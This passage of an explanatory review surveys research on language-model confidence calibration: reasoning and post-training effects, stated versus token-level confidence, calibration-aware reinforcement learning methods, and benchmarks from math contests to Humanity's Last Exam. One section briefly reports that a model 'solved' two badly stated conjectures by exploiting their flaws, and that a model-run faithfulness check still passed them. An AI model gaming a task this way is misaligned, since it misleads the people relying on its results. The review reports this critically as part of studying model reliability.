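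To test whether these mentions cause the problem, the researchers took 3,900 pieces of reasoning that contained the model's answer and replaced every mention of it with a blank marker. They then recalculated the probability of the same final answer. PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model achieved without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers didn't change, so accuracy can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that naming the answer inflates its probability, at least on these general-knowledge questions about pictures. The test is harder to interpret on mathematics, where blanking out random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps by removing steps of the calculation.

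*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar pattern in text-only language models. Reasoning before answering made models more confident in their answers, and the increase was larger for wrong answers and on topics that require reasoning. Most models became worse calibrated because they gave more wrong answers with high confidence.

### Scores over the whole reasoning text

If the final answer token is almost certain, the uncertainty may still show up earlier in the text. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduces DeepConf, a method that scores every token the model writes. At position *i*, it takes the *k* most probable tokens and averages their negative log-probabilities:

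$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the negative logarithms of the other candidates' probabilities are then very large. With *k* = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a score of 2.31, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.69.

Averaging these scores over the whole text helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but one doubtful step can barely change the average when the rest of a long text is routine. DeepConf therefore also averages over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest result. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) likewise focuses on the least probable tokens, since many of the others are generic. That choice seems to matter little there, because a plain average over the full text gave almost the same rankings (a correlation of 0.983).

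*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines 8,000 reasoning texts from a small open model on two mathematics tests and finds that DeepConf's score, which is the confidence of a text's lowest window, largely measures the text's length. Each window added as a text grows can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a long text can score badly even if none of its steps is especially doubtful.

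Models tend to write more on questions that are hard for them, so a score that falls with length partly reflects difficulty. But if length accounts for most of the score, counting tokens may work almost as well, and a user can do that without access to probabilities. The result needs checking on larger models and other subjects.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A base model has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Companies then post-train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, using example replies, human ratings and reinforcement learning.

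Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities. If a particular answer follows a certain kind of question 70% of the time, the best prediction for that answer is 70%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) builds on this with a theory that predicts a base model will be calibrated across the different meanings its answers can have, provided it can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. Written reasoning can break this condition, because the model may not know in advance which answer its reasoning will reach. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards, though it doesn't rule it out.

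*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that post-training harms calibration. It found that tuning on human feedback generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's token probabilities.

Most later comparisons between base and tuned models also changed the prompt, because tuned models normally receive questions in a chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of tuning from that of the prompt. It tested six open models on MMLU and measured ECE over the probabilities of all four options. The base models averaged an ECE of 6.2 points. The tuned models averaged 19.3 points with the same plain prompt and 22.0 with the chat format. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.8% and then 72.9%, so more wrong answers can't explain the higher ECE.

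The effect varied widely between models. With the chat format, ECE rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6.2 to 42.1 points for Gemma 3 4B.

This experiment shows that post-training as a whole harms calibration, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. One candidate is the reward model, which scores replies during training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give confident replies higher scores, whether or not the replies are correct.

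None of this directly explains why the gap is wider on hard questions. Post-training has less room to raise confidence on easy questions, because confidence can't go above 100%. Suppose a base model has 95% confidence on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, and post-training adds up to 30 points. The tuned model would have 100% and 90%, so the difference would shrink from 35 points to 10. This could partly explain why confidence falls so little as questions get harder, but the six-model comparison can't confirm it because it did not separate easy questions from hard ones.

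### Stated confidence against token-level confidence

A model writes "95%" the same way it writes any other text. It doesn't have to calculate the number from the probability of its answer, and familiar numbers are often the most likely to come next. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports that smaller base models often write 8 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Remarks in the prompt that express an attitude towards the model can raise its stated confidence without bringing it closer to its token probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was also higher in tuned models (28.7 points) than in base models (19.1 points).

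In 2023, stated confidence looked like the better option for models tuned on human feedback. Tian and colleagues compared it with what they call the models' conditional probabilities, which they estimated from ten sampled answers, so they were measuring sampling agreement. GPT-4's expected calibration error on trivia questions was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampling agreement. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figures were 0.350 and 0.445. Stated confidence was better calibrated on both sets, but still far off on the harder one.

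Tian and colleagues got better results by asking for several guesses with a probability for each. With four guesses, GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA fell to 0.198. Even then, Claude 1's stated confidence on science questions was worse calibrated than the agreement among its sampled answers.

A more recent audit found a large gap in the opposite direction on a hard test. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token-level confidence on the same questions. The audit's calibration errors show how much the models differed:

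| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token-level confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 49.7 points | 78.3 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 31.5 points | 67.3 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 19.2 points | 60.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 8.5 points | 62.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 12.5 points | 70.7 points |

Llama's average token-level confidence was at most 8.5 points above its accuracy, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between the two. That puts its token-level confidence at about 31% or lower, while its stated confidence was around 84%. Llama's token probabilities were low enough to reflect how hard the test was for it, but its stated confidence was not. Much of Gemma's overconfidence was already present in its token probabilities.

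The researchers took these token probabilities from single-token replies, so written reasoning can't have inflated them. Stated confidence came from a follow-up reply. On four easier tests, neither kind of confidence was consistently better calibrated. The ECE of stated confidence ranged from 32 points lower to 30 points higher than that of token-level confidence, depending on the model, test and prompt. The audit covers only small models, so the gap may be smaller in frontier models.

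The scoring method can also distort such comparisons. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that rescaling the token probabilities to cover only valid answer letters changed ECE by an average of 15 points, and in one case lowered it from 89 points to 7. When they asked models to reason before answering but scored only the first character of the reply, average accuracy on a set of science questions appeared to fall from 80% to 14%, a drop that would look like extreme overconfidence. Scoring the final answers instead recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

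The audit suggests that stated and token-level confidence diverge more on hard questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge* instead measures whether the two rise and fall together from one question to the next, across eight classification tasks. They mostly didn't, with an average correlation of only 0.135. The correlation tended to be higher on easier tasks, with a slope of 0.360, meaning it would rise by 0.36 as accuracy, corrected for guessing, went from chance to perfect. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.842 to 1.562, so the true trend could go either way.

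Leaving out one unusual task, about humorous changes to names, raised the slope to 1.067 (interval 0.075 to 2.058), but a result that depends on dropping one of eight tasks is weak. The slope was positive for 20 of 29 models, but the average across them was only 0.121 and again not clearly different from zero. It is therefore still uncertain whether the two signals generally diverge as tasks get harder, even though the gap on MMLU-Pro was large.

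### More confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

A model usually states its confidence in an answer it has just given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this matters. They showed models the same answer, once as the model's own earlier reply and once in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct.

On MMLU, the confidence percentages that models stated were on average 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. When models chose from a scale of words between "very low" and "very high", the average difference was 27 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points with percentages and 22 with words. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, though some models' confidence hardly changed there.

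The effect can make wrong answers harder to spot. The model had almost no confidence in some wrong answers when they came from the user, but up to 60% when they appeared as its own.

The experiment is good evidence that presentation changes confidence, but it doesn't measure exactly how much a model overrates the answers it actually gives. On MMLU, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so at least three of them were answers it had not chosen. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, asking about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

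Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. They didn't test this explanation, but their results count against a simple tendency to agree with the user, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

Moving the answer into the user's message is an easy way to reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't remove it. The confidence a model gives to four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for answers placed in the user's message.

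### Whether longer reasoning makes wrong answers more confident

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that longer reasoning can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In their account, the model settles on an answer early, and what it writes afterwards tends to support it. They call this "hypothesis lock-in". Their mathematical argument assumes that the first answer stays fixed, so it can't show that real models behave this way.

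Their experiment offers little support for the idea. Llama-3.1-8B answered up to 47 trick questions under four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking its work. Accuracy rose from 46.1% with no reasoning to 73.9% with the most reasoning, while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%, so overconfidence (the gap between confidence and accuracy) fell by half, from 49 points to 24.5. The model repeated one wrong answer with full confidence after brief reasoning, but a single example can't establish a general cause.

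The data also have serious problems. Only 42% of responses across the experiment were usable, and models may have been more likely to give a usable number when they were confident. The paper also reports an ECE of 1.5 points for the longest reasoning, which is impossible if the same answers were overconfident by 24.5 points on average.

Stronger evidence, however, suggests that longer reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved as they wrote more. The researchers attribute this to habits such as considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps. Giving ordinary models examples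 of this kind of reasoning also improved their calibration, which supports the explanation.

These results are compatible with those of Welch and colleagues. A model's reasoning can include doubts that lower the confidence it states, but still end by naming an answer, which makes that answer's token probability very high. Better calibration doesn't guarantee better ranking. Welch and colleagues also asked models whether their answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as a confidence score. On MathVista, this score's PRR rose from 0.473 to 0.557 when they prompted the standard model to reason, but was only 0.291 for the reasoning version.

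Welch and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence on every measure they used, even after accounting for whether the answer was correct. This suggests that the rise in answer probabilities comes from the content of the reasoning rather than its length. But a hard question can cause both long reasoning and doubt, so the finding doesn't show that making a model write more lowers its confidence.

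### Whether models notice that a question is hard

A model might also be overconfident because it doesn't recognize that a question is hard. In *Wrong and More Confident*, the models' difficulty ratings for the 60 economics problems were only weakly related to accuracy. Accuracy was 67% on the quarter of problems that models rated easiest, 68% and 59% on the next two quarters, and 38% on the quarter they rated hardest. The models could pick out many of the hardest problems, but they hardly distinguished among the rest.

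The study then added an irrelevant passage to each problem. This lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, but the models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale. The small change in ratings may be due to chance (*p* = 0.071), but there was no sign that the models saw the altered problems as harder. Accuracy fell 18 points on the problems they had rated easiest and 6 points on those they had rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because the models were already failing many of the hardest problems every time, so their accuracy on those problems couldn't fall further.

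*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion from 4,515 questions in Brazilian university entrance exams. Twenty models gave an answer, a confidence score and a difficulty rating in the same reply. They were less confident on questions they rated harder, and their accuracy fell steadily as their stated confidence fell. The answers they were most confident in were right more than 90% of the time.

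The link between confidence and rated difficulty is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that has just written a high confidence score may give a low difficulty rating to match. The link between confidence and accuracy is more informative because it uses the official answer key. However, average accuracy was 94% in the humanities and 63% in mathematics, so lower confidence in mathematics overall could produce part of this link.

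The two studies also asked for ratings at different times. Models in the economics study had to judge each problem before working on it, while those in the Brazilian study also had to answer the question. Solving a problem may reveal difficulties that aren't obvious from its wording. This would fit the good results of several models on LifeEval, where the difficulty is clear from the wording. Asking the same models to rate the same problems before and after solving them would test this explanation.

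## Competition problems and open conjectures in mathematics

Mathematics contests are a useful test of the hard-easy effect because their problems vary widely in difficulty, while the subject and the kind of answer stay much the same. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models on contest problems at three levels of difficulty. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH, a large collection of high-school contest problems. The AMC is an American school contest, and the AIME is a harder exam for students who do well in the AMC. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guesses are almost never right.

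### Calibration and ranking from MATH-500 to the AIME

The table below covers two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Fan and colleagues trained both with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, one on mathematics problems and the other on programming problems. They prompted each model to solve the problem, point out steps that might be wrong without changing the answer, and then give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The table therefore reports results for stated confidence, with ECE in percentage points.

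| Test | Maths-trained: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Code-trained: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.9% | 2.8 | 0.732 | 89.2% | 4.8 | 0.739 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.6% | 8.3 | 0.787 | 72.8% | 20.0 | 0.682 |
| AMC 2024 | 77.9% | 14.9 | 0.722 | 64.4% | 26.3 | 0.712 |
| AIME 2024 | 61.0% | 25.4 | 0.820 | 37.4% | 49.6 | 0.773 |
| AIME 2026 | 47.5% | 38.8 | 0.840 | 28.8% | 57.1 | 0.767 |
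| AIME 2025 | 45.1% | 39.6 | 0.826 | 27.6% | 58.7 | 0.780 |

For both models, ECE rises each time accuracy falls. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the code-trained model's average confidence was at most 86.3% on AIME 2025 and between 84.4% and 94.0% on MATH-500. Its confidence was probably near the upper limit on both benchmarks, since GRPO models were overconfident at most levels of confidence. If so, confidence fell by only about eight points from MATH-500 to AIME 2025 while accuracy fell by 62, so *s*, the number of points confidence moves for each point of accuracy, was about 0.125.

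The maths-trained model's AUROC was at least as high on the AIME as on MATH-500, even though its confidence was far too high on the AIME. One likely reason is that an AIME exam contains both fairly easy and very hard problems. Fan and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem, so a model can get a good AUROC by being more confident on the easier problems, even if it can't tell a good attempt at a problem from a bad one.

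Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth more than three percentage points of accuracy, and small differences in AUROC mean little. The rise in ECE is much too large to be a result of the small sample. Models may also have seen some of the problems in training, especially those in MATH, which dates from 2021. But the AIME 2026 problems are newer than Qwen3-8B, and the results on them are close to those on AIME 2025, so exposure to the AIME problems in training can't explain the overconfidence.

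Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and found a similar rise in ECE but much worse ranking. The ECE of stated confidence was 10.5 points on MATH-500 and 59.3 on AIME 2025, with AUROCs of 0.475 and 0.568. Stated confidence was already close to chance at separating correct from incorrect answers on the easier test, so its ranking could not get much worse on the harder one. Token-level confidence ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.726 on MATH-500 and 0.742 on AIME 2025, but its ECE still rose from 5.4 to 46.9 points. The prompt may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because Fan and colleagues had the model look for possible errors before stating its confidence.

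### How GRPO rewards answers

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, eight in both studies. A program compares each one with the known solution and gives it a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then works out an advantage for each answer from the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group:

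$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. A wrong answer gets −1.73 whether the model stated 99% confidence in it or 20%.

The reward therefore does nothing to keep confidence in line with accuracy, and training could push confidence up. In standard GRPO, every token in a reply has the same advantage, including those in the confidence number. If right answers tend to come with slightly higher numbers, training makes high numbers more common, including on wrong answers. Ma and colleagues saw average confidence on AIME 2024 rise from about 88% to more than 98% during training.

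In this kind of training, a model scores just as well with any mixture of right replies as with a single one. The reward therefore allows the probabilities to collapse onto one reply but doesn't require it. Their argument that overconfidence is built into the training, because a model scores best when it gives all its probability to a single right reply, overstates the case.

The results also don't show that GRPO makes calibration worse overall. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, extra training on mathematics lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on AIME 2025 from 71.4 to 39.6 points, because accuracy rose from 17.2% to 45.1%. In Ma and colleagues' results, the average ECE of stated confidence over five tests fell from 43.5 to 37.2 points. They claim that calibration got worse partly because a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 31 to 36 points. But this version should never be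 larger than ordinary ECE, and it is larger in several rows of their results.

### Adding confidence to the reward

RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a penalty for miscalibration to the reward. If *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$r = a - (q - a)^2$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if the model stated 90% confidence but only 0.01 if it stated 10%. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, where the reward is *p*². Because *p*² increases with *p*, in theory a model gains nothing by answering badly and stating low confidence.

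In practice, a single reward has to train both the answer and the confidence. Ma and colleagues show that when a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, the direction of change that improves accuracy fastest partly conflicts with the one that improves calibration fastest.

Their own method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), therefore uses two rewards. The tokens of the reasoning and answer get the ordinary reward for being right. The confidence tokens get a separate reward that is higher the closer the stated number is to a target:

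$$r_{\text{conf}} = -\,\bigl|\,q - \bigl(\lambda \bar a + (1-\lambda)\,a\bigr)\bigr|$$

Here *ā* is the share of the group's answers that are right, and λ sets its weight. With six right answers out of eight and equal weights, the target is 87.5% for a right answer and 37.5% for a wrong one. Including the group's result makes the target less dependent on luck, because one wrong answer to an easy question doesn't push the target to zero.

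Ma and colleagues prove that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence, but their proof assumes a penalty such as the squared error. DCPO uses the absolute error, which has a different optimum. Suppose a model gets a question right on three attempts out of four and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. With eight attempts and equal weights, it would get the highest reward by stating 87.5% confidence instead of 75%.

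### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues point out that models trained with any of these rewards still write only a few different confidence numbers, so many right and wrong answers tie. They find that the probabilities behind the numbers contain more information than the numbers do. When they replaced the number the maths-trained GRPO model wrote with the probability-weighted average of the digits it might have written, AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.866 on MATH-500 and from 0.826 to 0.900 on AIME 2025. ECE on AIME 2025 hardly changed, at 39.0 points.

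Their method, CREDO (short for "confidence readout"), has the model write no number at all. They add two special tokens to its vocabulary, H for high and L for low. After the answer and a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, the confidence is the probability of H as a share of the two:

$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(L)}$$

If H has a probability of 0.6 and L has 0.2, the confidence *c* is 0.75. This is a form of token-level confidence that uses tokens that exist only for this purpose. Training minimizes the squared error between *c* and the same kind of target as in DCPO. Because *c* is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can directly calculate which weight changes would bring *c* closer to the target. When the model writes its confidence as a number, training can only try different numbers and measure the reward for each.

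CREDO also uses the confidence to set how much the model learns from each answer. A wrong answer at 90% confidence, or a right one at 10%, counts for more in training than an answer whose result matched the confidence.

### Results of RLCR, DCPO and CREDO

The table compares the versions trained on mathematics, with ECE again in percentage points.

| Experiment | Method | MATH-500: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AIME 2025: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
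|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | GRPO | 93.9% | 2.8 | 0.732 | 45.1% | 39.6 | 0.826 |
| | RLCR | 93.2% | 7.8 | 0.843 | 38.2% | 34.5 | 0.871 |
| | DCPO | 94.4% | 4.8 | 0.813 | 47.8% | 38.8 | 0.882 |
| | CREDO | 95.3% | 5.1 | 0.926 | 50.4% | 12.9 | 0.941 |
| Ma and colleagues | GRPO | 88.0% | 10.5 | 0.475 | 28.3% | 59.3 | 0.568 |
| | RLCR | 90.2% | 5.1 | 0.782 | 24.1% | 13.4 | 0.621 |
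| | DCPO | 90.2% | 4.9 | 0.861 | 28.3% | 13.0 | 0.951 |

The two experiments gave different results for RLCR and DCPO on hard problems. Ma and colleagues found that both methods cut ECE on AIME 2025 by more than 45 points, while Fan and colleagues found cuts of five points and one point. The training was clearly not the same, since the GRPO models' accuracy on that exam differed by 17 points. Each team also found its own method best, and both sets of RLCR results come from researchers with a competing method, so an independent team would need to repeat the comparison.

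In both experiments, all the new methods rank answers better than plain GRPO on both the easier and the harder test. In Fan and colleagues' results, though, all three slightly worsened calibration on the easier test. RLCR's ECE of 7.8 points on MATH-500 is larger than its error rate of 6.8%, so at least one point of that ECE must come from underconfidence. Answer-free estimation had the same drawback on easy questions.

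RLCR was less accurate than GRPO on AIME 2025 in both experiments, by seven points in one and four in the other. The gap was smaller over all tests. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, RLCR averaged 56.5%, while GRPO averaged 60.4% normally and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, so most of the gap came from asking for a confidence number. DCPO showed no clear loss of accuracy, and CREDO was more accurate than GRPO. CREDO's gain seems to depend on giving more weight to surprising results. In one training run, its average accuracy was 75.3% with the extra weight and 72.1% without it, close to GRPO's 71.7%.

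A simpler approach achieved most of CREDO's improvement in calibration. Fan and colleagues left the GRPO training unchanged and trained a small classifier to predict, at the point where the model would give its confidence, whether the answer was right. In the same run, average ECE was 17.4 points for GRPO, 10.6 with the classifier and 9.4 for CREDO, and the classifier's AUROC was 0.902. The classifier's inputs probably matter a good deal, since one that Ma and colleagues trained only on token statistics had an AUROC of just 0.523 on AIME 2025.

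CREDO also did well on hard mathematics after training only on code, with an ECE of 14.6 points on AIME 2025 compared with GRPO's 58.7. On MATH-500, however, GRPO had the lower ECE, at 4.8 points compared with CREDO's 10.9. CREDO's most practical advantage for deciding which answers to review may be its finer confidence scale, which allowed 372 different thresholds over all the mathematics tests, compared with about 21 for GRPO. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, CREDO's error rate was 3.8% and GRPO's was 8.5%.

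### Counting the tokens on which two models disagree

These training methods require access to the model's weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, instead have a second, smaller model process the finished solution. At each position, they compare the two models' probabilities for the next token, *P* and *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

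*H* is entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over tokens. The divergence is 0 when the models agree completely and 1 when they have no likely tokens in common. The method counts the tokens where the divergence exceeds a threshold. A solution's confidence starts at 95% and falls by nine points for each such token, to a minimum of 5%.

Li and colleagues chose the threshold for each model family on 100 training problems from MATH, then used it unchanged on the contests. The table shows AUROC averaged over the eight open models they tested. The last row combines the count with the solution's average token probability.

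| Score | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 83% | 67% | 22% | 19% |
| AUROC: stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| AUROC: average token probability | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| AUROC: count of disagreements | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| AUROC: count and token probability | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Stated confidence ranked answers about equally well on all four tests, although accuracy fell by more than 60 points. This fits what Fan and colleagues found and extends it to more models. The disagreement count ranked answers best on MATH-500 but got worse on the AIME. A likely cause is that many solutions to hard problems contain ten or more disagreements, so they all get 5% and tie. The combined score, which has no such floor, did not get much worse. The threshold is probably not the cause, since its best value for one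 family of models was about the same on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

Li and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) on samples balanced so that half the answers were right. Average ECE was 35.0 points for stated confidence and 13.0 for the count. But balancing removes the drop in accuracy between tests, so these figures can't show whether overconfidence grows with difficulty. Balancing also favours any score that averages about 50%. A score calibrated on a balanced sample would be too low for the real MATH-500, where the models got 83% right, and too high for AIME 2025, where they got 19%.

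In the balanced samples, the average token probability changed little with difficulty. For Qwen2.5-7B it was about 95% on MATH-500 and 94% on AIME 2025, while the model's accuracy fell from 76% to 9%.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, but the study also included the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Two small Qwen models were used to count disagreements in its solutions. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers well, with an AUROC of 0.855, but its ECE was 40.8 points in the balanced sample. Lowering the stated confidence according to the number of disagreements reduced ECE to 6.3 points and barely changed AUROC (0.858). As with GRPO, asking for confidence in the same reply seemed to hurt the answers. DeepSeek's average accuracy on four contests fell from 57.5% to 51.5% when it had to state its confidence.

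### Predicting success on 100 open conjectures

Contest problems have known answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to predict its success on unsolved problems in geometric analysis. This field uses differential equations to study curved shapes and spaces.

On August 12, 2026, the model compiled a list of 100 conjectures, 50 obscure and 50 fairly well known. The researchers had asked for problems that the model had at least a 50% chance of settling, by proof or counterexample, in one or two focused sessions. Before trying to solve them, the model gave each conjecture a probability of success between 50% and 99%. These probabilities measure its confidence in future success rather than in a finished answer. Copies of the model then worked on the problems until September 1, with access to the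 web and software for calculations.

The study's main analysis excludes thirteen problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, and the model had wrongly listed five of those as open. Three more were not clear true-or-false questions. The other two (L2 and L30 in the study) were badly stated, and the model had solved them only by exploiting the mistakes. L2 allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the equation true of every function.

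The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, or 10.3%. Its average stated probability of solving them was 61.7%, so it was overconfident by 51 percentage points. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning each one a 50% probability.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
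| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

Part of the gap probably comes from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates are noisy, a list of problems it rated at 50% or more will include many that it rated too high by chance. Khaitan and colleagues also report that the model often reduced a conjecture to a simpler claim and mistakenly treated that as nearly a proof. The problem it rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove, and one it rated at 85% reduced to a claim about the signs of two expressions.

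The judging was careful but not independent of the model. A separate copy of the model first checked each claimed solution, and the research team included specialists in the field. The team also had every proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. This rules out errors in the steps, but the Lean statement could still differ from the original conjecture. To check for this, one model translated each Lean statement back into English and another compared the translation with the original. All 13 statements checked this way passed, including L2 and L30, so passing doesn't guarantee that a proof settles the problem mathematicians had in mind.

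The Lean proofs also assume more than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract mentions assumed geometric facts for "a couple of questions", but the appendix lists outside results as assumptions in eight of the nine solutions, and the ninth builds standard formulas into its definitions. Many of the outside results are established theorems that Lean's library doesn't contain. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the solutions may already have been in the literature.

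None of this changes the finding of overconfidence. If all nine solutions were invalid, the gap would be 62 points instead of 51. Counting all 100 problems as the model first listed them gives 13 solutions and an average probability of 62.4%, a gap of 49 points.

The evidence on ranking is much weaker. AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. However, two of the nine solutions share one argument and three share another, so there were about six separate successes. On the 92 problems that were open at the start, AUROC was 0.718, but a 95% interval allowing for related problems runs from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes chance (0.5). The researchers didn't report how much work went into each problem. If the model spent more effort on the problems it had rated highly, that alone could have made its ratings look informative.

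## Expert-level questions and Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions on more than a hundred academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the data company Scale AI built it because the best models already scored above 90% on older exams. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 people wrote questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. About 41% of the questions are mathematics. One of the others asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Only 24% are multiple choice, with at least five options each, so guessing rarely helps.

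### A filter that kept the questions models got wrong

Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several frontier models. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better on average than random guessing. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this screening. Reviewers with graduate degrees cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to the public set of 2,500, plus a private set.

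The low accuracy of the models used to filter the questions is therefore partly a result of the exam's design, as its creators acknowledge. These models still score above zero because a model can fail a question once and get it right on another attempt.

The filter also makes those models look overconfident, as selecting questions that a model got wrong always does. A filtered exam can show that a model was very confident in its mistakes, but not how often its very confident answers are wrong.

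Models released later are a fairer test because nobody chose the questions based on those models' mistakes, but they may share weaknesses with older models. Their developers also had access to the public questions, which is why the exam's creators list these models separately. Results on the private set could show whether a model has memorized answers, but Scale AI doesn't publish them.

### How the exam scores confidence

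Each model is prompted to give an explanation, a short answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini then compares the answer with the official one. The calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of 100 answers, sorted by confidence. Luck alone can easily move accuracy in a bin that size by four or five percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated model wouldn't score zero.

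A more useful reference point is a model that always states 100% confidence. Its calibration error would roughly equal its share of wrong answers, so the error would fall as accuracy rose, even though its confidence never changed. The last column below gives this error at each result's accuracy. The other figures come from the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, as of 24 November 2026. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

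| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error from always writing 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second place | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
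| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |

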